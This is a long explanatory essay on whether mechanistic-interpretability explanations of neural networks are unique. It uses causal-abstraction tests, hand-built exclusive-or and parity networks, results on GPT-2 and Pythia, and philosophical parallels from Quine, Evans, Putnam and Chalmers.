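Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many networks with different random starting weights, some of them trained on other logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. These medians exclude networks in which a search found no explanations. The circuit-first figures are also too low, because the search covered only circuits that omit more than 30 percent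 of the network, since listing larger ones would have taken too long. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this because a network that computes more gates has fewer neurons to spare for each one. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar small networks, likewise found more redundant circuits when the task was simpler and when the hidden layers were larger. So some of the multiplicity comes from networks having far more capacity than they need. Large networks usually have plenty of spare capacity for any one task, so this finding gives little reason to expect fewer explanations in them. In part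 of a network that classifies handwritten digits, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits.

### How two formulas can both score 1

It may seem impossible for one network to pass the causal test for two different formulas. But we can build a network by hand that does so with five hidden neurons. As before, each neuron replaces a negative result with zero:

| Layer | Activations, before replacing negative results with zero |
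|---|---|
| First hidden layer | a = A, b = B, n = A + B − 1 |
| Second hidden layer | r = a − n, s = b − a − n |
| Output | y = r + s |

The network's answer is 1 if y is positive and 0 otherwise. On the input (1, 1), for instance, a, b and n are all 1, so r and s are both 0 and the answer is 0.

The not-both formula is in the first hidden layer. We match "at least one" with a and b together, which count as 1 unless both are 0, and "not both" with n, which counts as 1 when it is 0. Suppose the base is (0, 0) and the source is (1, 1), both of which have the answer 0. If "at least one" takes its value from the source, both of the formula's intermediate values are 1, so the formula predicts that the answer will change to 1. In the network, a and b become 1 while n stays at 0. Then r is 1, s is 0, and the answer is 1, as predicted.

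The either-alone formula is in the second hidden layer, where r is "A alone" and s is "B alone". For example, the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0) both have the answer 1. If "B alone" takes its value from the source, "A alone" and "B alone" are both 0, so the formula predicts 0. Making the same change to s in the network leaves r and s both 0, and the network also outputs 0.

Each of the four intermediate values has sixteen pairs of base and source, and the network gives the predicted answer in all 64 cases, so both formulas have an IIA of 1.

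The test is working correctly here. Each formula correctly predicts what happens when someone swaps its own intermediate values, and neither predicts anything about swapping the other's, so no interchange intervention could favor one formula over the other. Both formulas even follow from a single, longer description of the network, which goes from a, b and n to r and s and then to the answer. They conflict only if each is taken to be the only way the network computes exclusive-or.

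The not-both and either-alone formulas describe the network in the same amount of detail. Each has two intermediate values that are either 0 or 1, and neither formula is a summary of the other. Different levels of detail also produce different explanations, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out that any circuit is trivially an interpretation of itself. But level of detail does not explain the difference between these two formulas.

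### Rival algorithms and rival places

Méloux and colleagues counted both rival algorithms and rival places for the same algorithm as incompatible explanations. This difference matters for Quine's problem. Suppose we add a third hidden layer to the hand-built network, and this layer only copies r and s. The either-alone formula would then have an IIA of 1 in two layers, so it would count as two explanations. But nobody would say that the network now has two ways of computing exclusive-or.

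Quine's problem is about rival algorithms. Two boys who learned English from the same textbook follow the same grammar, even if their brains store it in different places. Evans's criterion also requires only that a speaker have a state for a name, and doesn't specify where it is. Having several possible locations is more of a problem for Wright's question about how to count inner states.

Both formulas passed, so the example network does raise Quine's problem, although the total of 159 does not separate the two kinds of rivalry. The circuit-first results also support this conclusion, because each circuit has on average more than five hundred interpretations, which assign different gates to the same neurons and connections.

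Researchers have since found that explanations of real language models are not unique either, though the competing explanations mostly differ in where in the model they locate the computation. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how the language model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They searched for one circuit and then for another, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each gave the right answer every time when everything else was switched off. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1 percent of all the connections in either.

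The result shows that more than one circuit can do the task, but not that GPT-2 has two separate algorithms for choosing the name. When they switched off the 1,158 connections of one circuit and kept all the others, the model was right only 46 percent of the time, about what guessing between two names would achieve. The connections they kept included all but 96 of the other circuit's. So either those 96 are important, or the rest of the model interferes with a circuit that works well alone.

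*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether different circuits compute different things. The task was to copy a sequence, so that after "A B C D", followed later by "A B C", the model has to produce "D". They extracted 75 circuits from five models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits differed, even between repeated runs with words of the same frequency. But connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and the model could use internal values from one group of words in place of those from another. In all but the smallest model, a core of shared connections recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. This suggests that the circuits are different acceptable outlines of the same algorithm. The same tests did find a difference in small networks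 trained to follow two different rules, so they are capable of detecting one.

*Explanation Multiplicity (2026)*, however, starts from the finding of Méloux and colleagues and reports that its own rival circuits are not functionally interchangeable. A difference in wiring is therefore poor evidence of whether two circuits are interchangeable, and someone has to check what they do.

Small groups of neurons can also stand in for one another. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used riddles that need two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba, then from Simba to the villain Scar. Copying the activations of twelve chosen neurons from a question about the first step often made a model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz tested all of them for each riddle. Across three models, the full group changed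 the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it alone. This was much more common when the model had been unsure of its answer. But activations from an unrelated riddle also weakened the right answer considerably, so some of these subsets may merely disrupt the model's reasoning, and the 17 cases don't count as 17 examples of rival algorithms.

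### What the small networks leave open

The clearest evidence for rival algorithms therefore still comes from toy networks. A network with six hidden neurons and four possible inputs offers few cases in which two formulas could give different results. One algorithm failed badly on the equality network, which had endlessly many inputs, but only three candidates were tested, so this doesn't show that larger tasks have unique explanations.

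Méloux and colleagues also allowed only variables with two values. The activation of the neuron that adds A and B is the number of 1s in the input, and the readings "and" and "or" each lose part of that information. With a variable that can be 0, 1 or 2, a researcher could say that the neuron counts the 1s, and would not have to choose between the two readings. Some of the 45,543 explanations are probably fragments of a better one in this sense. But variables with more values would also allow new candidate explanations, as would alignment maps that rotate the activations. The unrestricted maps in Sutter and colleagues' proof would allow even more.

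A third limit is that IIA doesn't measure the inner variables, so some of the 159 mappings might fail the full definition of constructive abstraction. But even that definition doesn't always leave only one explanation, since both formulas satisfy it in the hand-built network. Neurons in the same layer don't affect one another, so after any permitted intervention the remaining intermediate value and the answer are both still correct.

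### Choosing among explanations

The traditional way to break such ties is to prefer the simplest explanation, and Méloux and colleagues consider it. But Quine thought his problem arose only for grammars of comparable simplicity, where this preference would not help. For exclusive-or, both formulas have three operations if "not both" and "A and not B" each count as one. If every "not" counts separately, the not-both formula has four and the either-alone formula has five. Which formula is simpler depends on which operations we count as basic, and a single neuron can compute any of them.

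Counting parts of the network doesn't single out one explanation either. A series of blog posts that includes *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* repeated the circuit search on a smaller exclusive-or network, with two hidden layers of two neurons, and found perfect circuits with the same number of connections but different wiring. Chen and colleagues found a circuit for GPT-2's task with just three connections, then found other good circuits that lacked each of the three. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* found that training methods that push a network to use fewer parts correlate only weakly with uniqueness.

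"Simplest" also has several meanings. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability (2026)* distinguishes four kinds of minimal circuit. The strictest requires that no working circuit has fewer parts, and the loosest only that at least one part is indispensable. Of the two in between, one requires that no single part can be removed, and the other that no group of parts can be. These middle two can differ because two parts may cancel each other out, so that the circuit fails if either is removed alone but still works if both are.

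Even if one explanation were simplest by every measure, we would still need a reason to think that the network uses it. Training rewards right answers, and the network may not reach them in the way that is shortest for us to describe. Before Chomsky, linguists could choose the simplest grammar without this worry because they didn't claim that it was in speakers' minds.

A second response is to accept several explanations and use whichever suits the purpose. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against the assumption that every network has one true decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the real level. The paper argues that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

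The hand-built network shows why this can be sensible. If n is damaged and always 0, the not-both formula correctly predicts that the network will compute plain "or". The either-alone formula has no variable for n, so it gives no prediction. If r is damaged instead, the either-alone formula is the useful one. An engineer could keep both formulas without choosing between them.

But much of the case for pluralism comes from explanations that differ in aim or level of detail, and Méloux and colleagues held both fixed. They accept that prediction and control may not require a unique explanation, but they think the lack of one becomes a problem if an explanation is supposed to provide understanding. This seems right, so the pragmatic response leaves Quine's question unanswered, because two equivalent grammars can both be useful to a linguist without either being true of the speaker.

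The remaining response is to raise the standard an explanation must meet. Méloux and colleagues suggest stronger constraints based on causal abstraction, or requiring an explanation to pass several tests at once, and the same group later proposed a stricter metric. They also accept that it may be impossible to single out one explanation without further assumptions.

Extra tests in the blog series narrowed the choice of circuit but did not settle it. Adding noise to the inputs, or using inputs far outside the training range, did not separate the two best circuits. Interventions on the neurons inside the circuits slightly favoured one of them. The clearest difference came from a test involving the neurons outside. It ran the network on two inputs and combined a circuit's activations from one run with the rest of the network's activations from the other, to see whether the answer followed the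 circuit or the rest of the network. One set of neurons scored higher than all the others, but several ways of connecting those neurons computed exclusive-or, and they all had the same score on these tests.

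## Untrained language models that pass the causal test

The hand-built exclusive-or network passed the causal test for two formulas, even though each variable was assigned its own whole neurons. Sutter and colleagues studied the opposite extreme, in which a researcher may re-describe a layer's activations in any invertible way. They proved that, under five assumptions, a network then passes the test for every algorithm that solves its task. They also found re-descriptions under which untrained language models with random weights passed almost perfectly.

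The theorem threatens Quine's contrast between fitting and guiding. Evans looked to inner causes to determine which of several equivalent grammars guides a speaker. If any invertible redescription of those causes is acceptable, and brains are similar enough to these networks, then every grammar that fits a speaker also guides him.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers interchange interventions on one variable or several, including those that take a value from a run that already contains a swap. It rests on five assumptions:

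| Assumption | Why it is often reasonable | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| One could number all the possible inputs, even if the list never ended | Texts are finite strings from a finite stock of symbols, and a digital image has finitely many pixels and colours | Inputs that vary continuously |
| Different inputs give different activations in every layer | Transformers, the networks behind most language models, satisfy this with probability 1 when their weights are random and nobody rounds the numbers | Layers with few neurons, or layers that turn many different results into zero |
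| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | Language models seem able to produce every word in their vocabulary | Models with too few dimensions for their vocabulary |
| The network has room for the algorithm: a neuron for each variable, in the right order, and a spare neuron in each layer | Large networks have far more neurons than most algorithms have variables | Very small networks |
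| The network solves the task | Researchers rarely look for an algorithm in a network that fails at the task | Untrained networks |

The fifth assumption requires the algorithms to give the same answers as the network, just as Quine's two grammars yield the same sentences. A network that adds numbers therefore does not count as implementing an algorithm that sorts them.

### How a free map succeeds

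The proof is easiest to follow in the network that has memorised the equality task using one hidden neuron for each of the sixteen inputs. Its output is the sum of the neurons for matching pairs, and a sum above one half means "match". No rotation can find B1, the comparison of the first pair, but a free map can.

Reading each input's digits as a binary number gives it a number from 0 to 15, so (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13 and (1, 0, 0, 0) is 8. The map can then turn the sixteen activations on each input into sixteen copies of that input's number, so input 13 produces sixteen 13s. Each copy identifies the whole input, so any one of them is enough to work out B1 or B2. The first copy can stand for B1 and the second for B2, with the other fourteen left unused.

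If input 13 is the base and input 8 is the source, swapping the first new value gives an 8 followed by fifteen 13s. No input produces this combination, so we can still choose the activations the map turns it back into. The circuit predicts "match" because the first pair of input 8 differs and so does the second pair of input 13, so we choose activations that give this answer, such as 1.001 for the neuron that belongs to (0, 0, 0, 0) and zero for all the others.

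Swapping B1, B2 or both can produce 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 combinations, only sixteen of which occur on ordinary inputs. Each of the other 4,080 needs its own activations for the map to be invertible. There are enough distinct values, since the next combination can have 1.002 and the one after that 1.003. Once every combination has its own activations, the memorising network has an IIA of 100 percent for a circuit that compares the pairs.

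The general proof works the same way. If a layer keeps all the information about the input, the map can put a complete record of the input into every new value. If the layer can also lead to any output, the map can send each unfamiliar combination to activations that give the answer the algorithm predicts. The spare values carry the record forward, so the same construction works in the next layer.

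In this construction, the map computes the comparison. Its builder must consult the circuit to decide where each of the 4,080 combinations should go, and the network never uses those decisions when it runs normally. By the same method, a theorist could re-describe the brain of someone who had memorised Evans's hundred sentences so that he appeared to have a separate state for each word, even though he could still forget "Fa" without forgetting anything else.

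### Maps that a search can find

A map that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues repeated the search on a network for the equality task, with three hidden layers of sixteen neurons. They compared three kinds of map. The first left the neurons as they were, the second could rotate the activations, and the third was an invertible neural network that could bend and stretch them. They trained the last two on more than a million interchange interventions and scored all three on 10,000 new ones.

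With rotations, IIA for the algorithm that computes both comparisons fell substantially by the third hidden layer, much as in the earlier study by Geiger, Wu and colleagues. With the non-linear maps, IIA was close to 100 percent in every layer. The fall may therefore mean only that rotations can no longer isolate the comparisons by that layer, although it had seemed to show where the network stores them.

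They then tested the same network before training, when its weights were random. The most complex map reached an IIA of more than 80 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. The map had not simply memorised its training examples, because the score came from new interventions on objects that the search had never used.

The theorem doesn't cover this case, because an untrained network does not solve the task. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel out, and the network still gives wrong answers. But every run that counted towards the IIA included a swap. A swap nearly always creates a combination that no input produces, and the map can send that combination to activations that lead to the right answer. A network can therefore fail at a task and still have a high IIA for an algorithm that solves it.

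The language models had between 31 million and 410 million weights and came from Pythia, a family whose developers published copies saved at different stages of training. Like GPT-2, they were given sentences to complete with a name, such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The candidate algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. If the giver is named first, the algorithm answers with the second name, and otherwise it answers with the first.

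Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but with non-linear maps, untrained models of every size had near-perfect IIA. The two smallest models scored somewhat lower after training than before, though they could still be aligned. Sutter and colleagues suspect that training confined these models' activations to fewer directions, which made the information harder for the map to use.

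They also followed the largest model through its training:

| Map | IIA for the model with 410 million weights |
|---|---|
| Non-linear, eight layers | Near-perfect throughout, including before training |
| Non-linear, four layers | Near-perfect for most of training, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| Non-linear, one or two layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Linear | Near-perfect only in the fully trained model |

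The model began to get the task right around step 3,000. The linear map's score improved as the model did, while the eight-layer map was just as successful before the model had learned anything. An untrained transformer's activations still contain the words of the sentence in scrambled form. A powerful enough map can compute from these activations who is giving the mango to whom, then produce new activations that lead to the right name.

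These results depend partly on how well the search for a map goes. For the smallest model, the search made almost no progress for thousands of steps before it suddenly succeeded. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five versions of the largest model, trained from different random starts, they could not find a good map for one of them. They attributed this to poor training of the map.

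### The algorithm that stayed near 50 percent

On the equality task, IIA for the algorithm that only stores the first object stayed near 50 percent, whether Sutter and colleagues used the neurons as they were, rotations or non-linear maps. According to the theorem, a suitable map should exist if the network meets the assumptions.

The network seems to keep enough information for a map to recover the identity of the first object. To check this, they ran it on 1.28 million random inputs, repeated the test with ten different random seeds, and found no two inputs that gave the same activations. But the activations for some inputs were much closer together than for others. In the third layer, the smallest distance they found between two inputs that agreed on both comparisons was about 0.0003. For inputs that disagreed on at least one comparison, it was about 0.015, nearly fifty times as large.

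A further test suggests that the maps were too simple. When trained on the usual 1.28 million examples, the non-linear map reached no more than 55 percent accuracy even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000, it exceeded 99 percent, though fitting so few examples is little evidence that it would work on new ones. The failure therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that a map exists.

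Geiger, Harding and Icard emphasise how hard it was to learn the required interventions. That is fair for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the others were easy to align, even with a random network. The practical search still distinguishes some algorithms from others, but it does so by how difficult the map is to learn, which is related to but different from what the network computes.

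### Two networks taught different procedures

The experiment closest to Quine's Danish schools used a task with three pairs of objects. Write P, Q and R for the claims that the first, second and third pairs are the same. The answer is "yes" if Q is true and at least one of P and R is true. There are two obvious ways to work this out:

- The factored procedure finds Q and "P or R", then checks that both are true.
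- The expanded procedure finds "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks that at least one is true.

By the distributive law of logic, the two procedures always agree. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to use the factored procedure and another to use the expanded one. They did this by performing swaps during training and rewarding the network for responding as the chosen procedure predicts. Both networks ended up with more than 99.9 percent of their answers right, so nobody could have told from the answers which "school" a network had attended. They then tested each network for both procedures, with these results from the second layer on:

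| Network trained on | Linear maps: IIA for its own procedure | Linear maps: IIA for the other procedure | Non-linear maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanded procedure | About 1.00 | About 0.75 | Almost no difference between the procedures |
| Factored procedure | About 1.00 | About 0.65 | Perfect for both procedures |

The causal test identifies the procedure each network was taught when the maps are linear. This is the kind of evidence Quine asked for, from a case where the right answer is known. When the maps are non-linear, the test no longer distinguishes two networks that differ.

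The result also limits what follows from the theorem. The linear scores and the training history both show which procedure these networks use, so the non-linear scores don't imply that there is no fact about it. But the training had put the variables into whole neurons, where a linear map was bound to find them. A network that learns a procedure on its own may store its variables in a form that is harder for a linear map to find.

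### Rocks, walls and word processors

Philosophers have faced a similar problem since the 1980s. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system, such as a rock, runs every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and rules for which state follows which. Shagrir mentions the philosopher John Searle's similar claim that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar.

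*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) describes Putnam's construction, which compares a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Outside influences such as radiation keep changing the rock, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam labels all the states the rock passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and those from the other three minutes B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine does.

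Chalmers objected that this matches only one run of the machine. The machine would go from A to B whenever it was in A, but under slightly different conditions the rock might have gone from a state in group A to one in neither group. A machine may also have rules for states it doesn't enter on a particular run, and Putnam's construction provides nothing in the rock that would follow them. Chalmers argued that a system runs an automaton only if it *would* make each transition if it were in the relevant state. Bishop (2002) replied in *Counterfactuals cannot count* with the weaker claim that over a limited period every open system goes through the states of an automaton running a program.

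Chalmers soon found that his own requirement was too easy to meet, at least for automata that take no input. A system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it meets the requirement for every such automaton, though it is hardly running them all. Each dial position can stand for a different starting state, and the ticks of the clock for the states that follow. Every transition then happens as it should, and would have happened from any other starting state too.

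His solution was to use automata whose states have several components. As Geiger, Harding and Icard summarise it, each component must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do. Causal abstraction requires much the same thing, since each variable must have its own group of neurons and respond correctly to interventions.

The theorem shows that this demand is also easy to meet if the parts may come from any re-description of the system. Geiger, Harding and Icard call it "an even stronger triviality argument", but in one respect it is weaker than Putnam's. It applies only to systems that solve the task and keep track of their inputs, which rules out rocks. The demand can therefore still distinguish a calculator from a rock, but not one way of calculating from another.

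Chalmers also considered the objection that Putnam's groups of states are unnatural. He set it aside because he saw no objective way to distinguish natural states from unnatural ones. Anyone who wants to restrict alignment maps needs such a distinction, at least for neural networks.

### Linear maps

Researchers usually restrict the map to be linear, such as a rotation. Linear maps are a good starting point because a neuron adds up weighted activations, so it can respond directly to a value stored along any one direction. If a value is stored nonlinearly, the network would generally need extra neurons or layers to extract it. A linear map therefore finds values that the next step of the computation could easily use, whereas the map for the memorising network finds values that no later neuron uses.

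Geiger, Harding and Icard list studies that use linear maps to locate variables in tasks including arithmetic, factual recall, game playing and syntax. They knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because all of these studies assumed that any variables present would be linear, and a search limited to linear maps will not find a non-linear variable.

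Smaller networks provide exceptions. Some recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, learn to repeat a sequence by storing each symbol as a direction and its position as a magnitude. The same symbol at several positions can then share one direction, differing only in magnitude, so no rotation separates the positions. Other supposed exceptions are less serious. For instance, language models place the days of the week around a circle, but a rotation can still isolate the plane containing the circle.

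Sutter and colleagues were inclined to favour linear maps, because the linear scores rose as the largest Pythia model learned its task, but they said they could not formally justify this intuition. They also found linear maps with a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even a linear map may learn some of the task. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines a representation more strictly, allowing only linear maps that never magnify their inputs. This limits what a map can do, but the limit is a stipulation too.

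In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider a network whose values have already been divided into blocks, one for each variable of an algorithm. They prove that a re-description is guaranteed to preserve every constructive abstraction built on those blocks exactly when it re-describes each block separately, in any invertible way, however non-linear, and then perhaps rearranges the values.

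Their example of a harmful re-description starts with two variables, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1. It replaces X1 with a new variable Y1 that is 1 when X1 and X2 differ, and keeps X2 under the name Y2. Setting X1 to 0 was an ordinary intervention that fixed a single variable at one value, but in the new description it means copying the current value of Y2 into Y1, which is not an ordinary intervention on a single variable. The translation that turned one equality circuit into the other mixed two variables in the same way.

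The danger comes from mixing variables, which non-linear maps can do without limit. Some mixtures are harmless for a particular algorithm, as Zaghw and colleagues point out, but only re-descriptions that keep the blocks separate are safe for every algorithm. This is close to what Johnson wanted for equivalent grammars, a way to tell changes of notation from changes of substance. But someone has to choose the blocks before the result can be applied. In the network with the 20-degree tilt, the rotation that reveals the two inputs mixes the two neurons, so it is forbidden if the neurons are the blocks and unnecessary if the tilted axes are.

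Even a good argument for linear maps would not produce a unique explanation, because the hand-built exclusive-or network passes the causal test for two formulas without any map.

### The price of a complicated map

Another approach is to allow any map but penalize its complexity. Before causal abstraction became popular, language model researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a property, such as whether a word is plural, from a network's activations. A powerful probe can succeed even if the network doesn't use the property, because the probe can compute it from whatever information about the word remains in the activations.

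Sutter and colleagues recount several proposed remedies. John Hewitt and Percy Liang controlled for how much a probe could memorise. Tiago Pimentel and colleagues measured the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity, and Elena Voita and Ivan Titov favoured probes that allow a short description of the data. None became the accepted solution. Causal abstraction was supposed to avoid the problem by intervening on the network instead of only reading from it, but the choice of a map reintroduces the problem.

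A penalty would count against the map for the memorising network. The 20-degree rotation takes one number to specify, while the free map needs a table with an entry for each of 4,080 combinations. A programmer could shorten the table by writing the rule for combining B1 and B2 into the map, but then the map would obviously contain the algorithm.

Requiring a map to be simpler than the algorithm it reveals would reject the rotations that seem most informative. A general rotation of sixteen neurons takes 120 numbers to specify, while the equality circuit has only three comparisons. Any looser rule has to specify how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. If one algorithm has an IIA of 95 percent with a rotation and another has 100 percent with a one-layer non-linear map, the definition of causal abstraction doesn't determine which is the better explanation.

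The trade-off between the map's complexity and IIA is still worth reporting. In the largest Pythia model, the complexity needed for near-perfect IIA fell as the model learned the task, from eight layers to one or two and almost to a linear map. This seems a reasonable sign that the model was taking over computation that the map had been doing. But the complexity needed is a matter of degree, whereas Quine asked which of two grammars a speaker follows.

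### Cheap implementation and new cases

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network can easily count as running an algorithm in their minimal sense. They point out that any translation that passes the test gives a researcher complete control, at least in principle, because it specifies what to change in the network to get any effect the algorithm predicts. They suggest reading the theorem's proof as instructions for making such changes.

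They judge whether the algorithm also explains much by whether it helps with prediction. A researcher sees only a sample of what a system does, and usually wants to know what it will do with new inputs or after more training. An algorithm helps with this if the network handles new inputs using the same variables. That is unlikely if the variables exist only in a complicated map, so prediction gives an indirect reason to prefer simple maps.

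Another Pythia experiment supports this. In the main experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different sentences, but the same names could appear in both sets. When they used entirely different names for testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model with 410 million weights, so that model's earlier success had depended on testing the map with names used to train it. For the trained model, the non-linear map was still perfect and the linear one did reasonably well.

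However, the kind of new case matters. In the equality task, every test used objects absent from the map's training data, and the random network still scored above 80 percent. Those objects were lists of numbers from the same range as before, so a map could probably handle them by interpolating between familiar ones. A map cannot interpolate as easily from "Juana" to an unfamiliar name.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested more directly whether knowing a model's inner variables helps to predict when it will get an unfamiliar question right. In one task, their main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had to say whether an item's price lay between two dollar amounts. They then changed something that should not matter, such as the currency sign, or added typos. With the typos, the model's accuracy fell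 from 96 to 80 percent.

Their best method begins with a rotation that locates a variable on ordinary questions. It then inserts the variable's value from a new question into several questions that the model has already answered correctly. If those answers change as the algorithm implies they should, the new question has probably produced a proper value for the variable, and the method predicts a correct answer. Otherwise, it predicts a mistake.

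Huang and colleagues scored each method by the chance that it would rank a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect method scores 1. These are some of the results on altered questions, with the model's own confidence (the probability it gives to its answer) for comparison:

| Task and change | Inserting the variable's value | Best score from the model's confidence |
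|---|---|---|
| Price between two amounts, different currency format | 0.856 | 0.631 |
| Naming the person who receives something, different language | 0.997 | 0.767 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Following an instruction, greater length | 0.860 | 0.931 |

Inserting the value worked best in eight of the ten altered settings and improved the average score by 13.84 percent over earlier methods. The advantage was smaller for the multiple-choice questions, which cover many subjects and have no single known algorithm. So a linear variable that passes the causal test can provide information about the model that the model's confidence does not.

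Prediction can also distinguish between explanations with the same IIA. The two measures generally rose together, but some variables in early layers had an IIA close to 1 and were poor predictors on altered questions. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these values easily whether or not it answers correctly. They would prefer the version of a variable that predicts better.

### Predicting the mistakes of equivalent procedures

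All this helps to choose between possible locations for a variable, and to expose a map that itself performs the computation credited to the network. Choosing between extensionally equivalent grammars is harder. Two such grammars agree on every sentence, even untested ones, so nothing said by a speaker who follows either without error can favour one over the other. Huang and colleagues took the more promising approach of predicting mistakes, but they used one algorithm for each task and did not compare equivalent alternatives.

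Such a comparison could distinguish the two procedures for the three-pair task. If either inner variable of the factored procedure gets stuck at "false", the answer is always "no", which is wrong for three of the eight combinations of truth and falsity for P, Q and R. If the same happens to either inner variable of the expanded procedure, the answer is wrong for only one combination. A network's mistakes could therefore be evidence about its procedure, just as Evans hoped to learn from what speakers forget.

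But unfamiliar inputs may not cause mistakes of this kind. Suppose the objects in the first pair are of a new type and the network wrongly classifies them as the same. Both procedures then start with the same wrong value for P, and because they are equivalent, they give the same answer. An unfamiliar input can make their answers differ only if an error occurs after the objects have been compared, or if a network with the expanded procedure evaluates Q twice and gets two different results.

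Likewise, someone who mishears a word will be misled in the same way by either of two equivalent grammars, provided that both give every sentence the same meaning. A limit on memory would tell us more about which grammar a listener has. If he builds units as he hears them, he can complete one after every letter of "aaaa" with the left-branching grammar, but with the right-branching grammar he has to wait until the string ends. If he can hold only a few uncombined letters in memory, he should fail on long strings with the right-branching grammar but not with the left-branching one. That prediction also depends on how he uses the grammar. If he started from the whole sentence and worked down to its parts, the left-branching grammar would be the harder one.

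## Left-first and right-first grouping, from three bits to the syntax of language models

Quine could find no question for native speakers that would settle whether the parts of "ABC" are AB and C or A and BC. With a network, a researcher can look for the parts directly. In the invented example below, the researcher can sometimes, but not always, use an interchange intervention to decide between two such groupings.

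The task is to find the parity of three bits, a, b and c. The answer is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. Write "a xor b" for the exclusive-or of a and b. There are two obvious ways to find the answer:

- The left-first algorithm finds a xor b, then takes the exclusive-or of the result and c.
- The right-first algorithm finds b xor c, then takes the exclusive-or of a and the result.

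On the input (1, 1, 0), left-first has the inner value 0 and right-first has the inner value 1, but both give the answer 0. Their answers also agree on the other seven inputs. To keep the networks small, we assume that a single unit can compute an exclusive-or, although an ordinary network would need a few neurons.

### A layer that copies

Network 1 has three hidden units, which copy a, b and c. The output unit reads all three and computes their parity in one step.

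To test the left-first algorithm, we match its inner variable with the units for a and b together, which count as 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. To test the right-first algorithm, we do the same with the units for b and c. Let the base be (0, 0, 1) and the source (1, 0, 0), both of which have the answer 1:

| Algorithm | Units swapped | Inner value from the source | Predicted answer | Units after the swap | Network's answer |
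|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-first | Those for a and b | 1 | 1 xor 1 = 0 | 1, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Right-first | Those for b and c | 0 | 0 xor 0 = 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Both algorithms correctly predict that the answer will change. With eight possible bases and eight possible sources, there are 64 swaps for each algorithm, and the network gives the predicted answer every time. Both therefore have an IIA of 100 percent, without a rotation or any other special map.

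These two perfect scores show only that Network 1 computes parity, which was never in dispute. Swapping the units for a and b puts the network in exactly the state that the ordinary input (1, 0, 1) would produce, and any network that solves the task gets that input right. The test was supposed to examine inner causes, but here it only tests outputs.

Network 1 takes in all three bits at once, so it doesn't group them. The check that Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran on BERT would give a researcher some warning of this, because the pair of units that seems to store a xor b splits cleanly into one unit for a and one for b.

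### A layer that forgets

Network 2 starts with the same three copies, but its second layer has only two units. One computes a xor b and the other copies c. The output unit computes the xor of their values.

In the second layer, the left-first algorithm passes on all 64 swaps. For example, the base (0, 0, 1) gives the two units the values 0 and 1, and the source (1, 0, 0) gives them 1 and 0. Swapping the source's first value into the base leaves the units at 1 and 1, so the answer is 0, as the algorithm predicts.

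The right-first algorithm has to combine a from the base with b xor c from the source, and this layer contains neither. The inputs (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1) leave its units in the same state, and so do (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Using the first two as bases and the others as sources gives four combinations:

| Base | Source | Left-first predicts | Right-first predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
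| (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |

A researcher starts from the same activations in all four rows, so the network must give the same answer in all four, whatever map he applies to this layer and whatever part of the result he swaps. Right-first predicts 0 twice and 1 twice, so it is wrong at least twice. The 64 pairs divide into sixteen groups like this one, and right-first can't do better than 50 percent in any of them. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues doesn't apply, because it assumes that every layer keeps all the information about the input.

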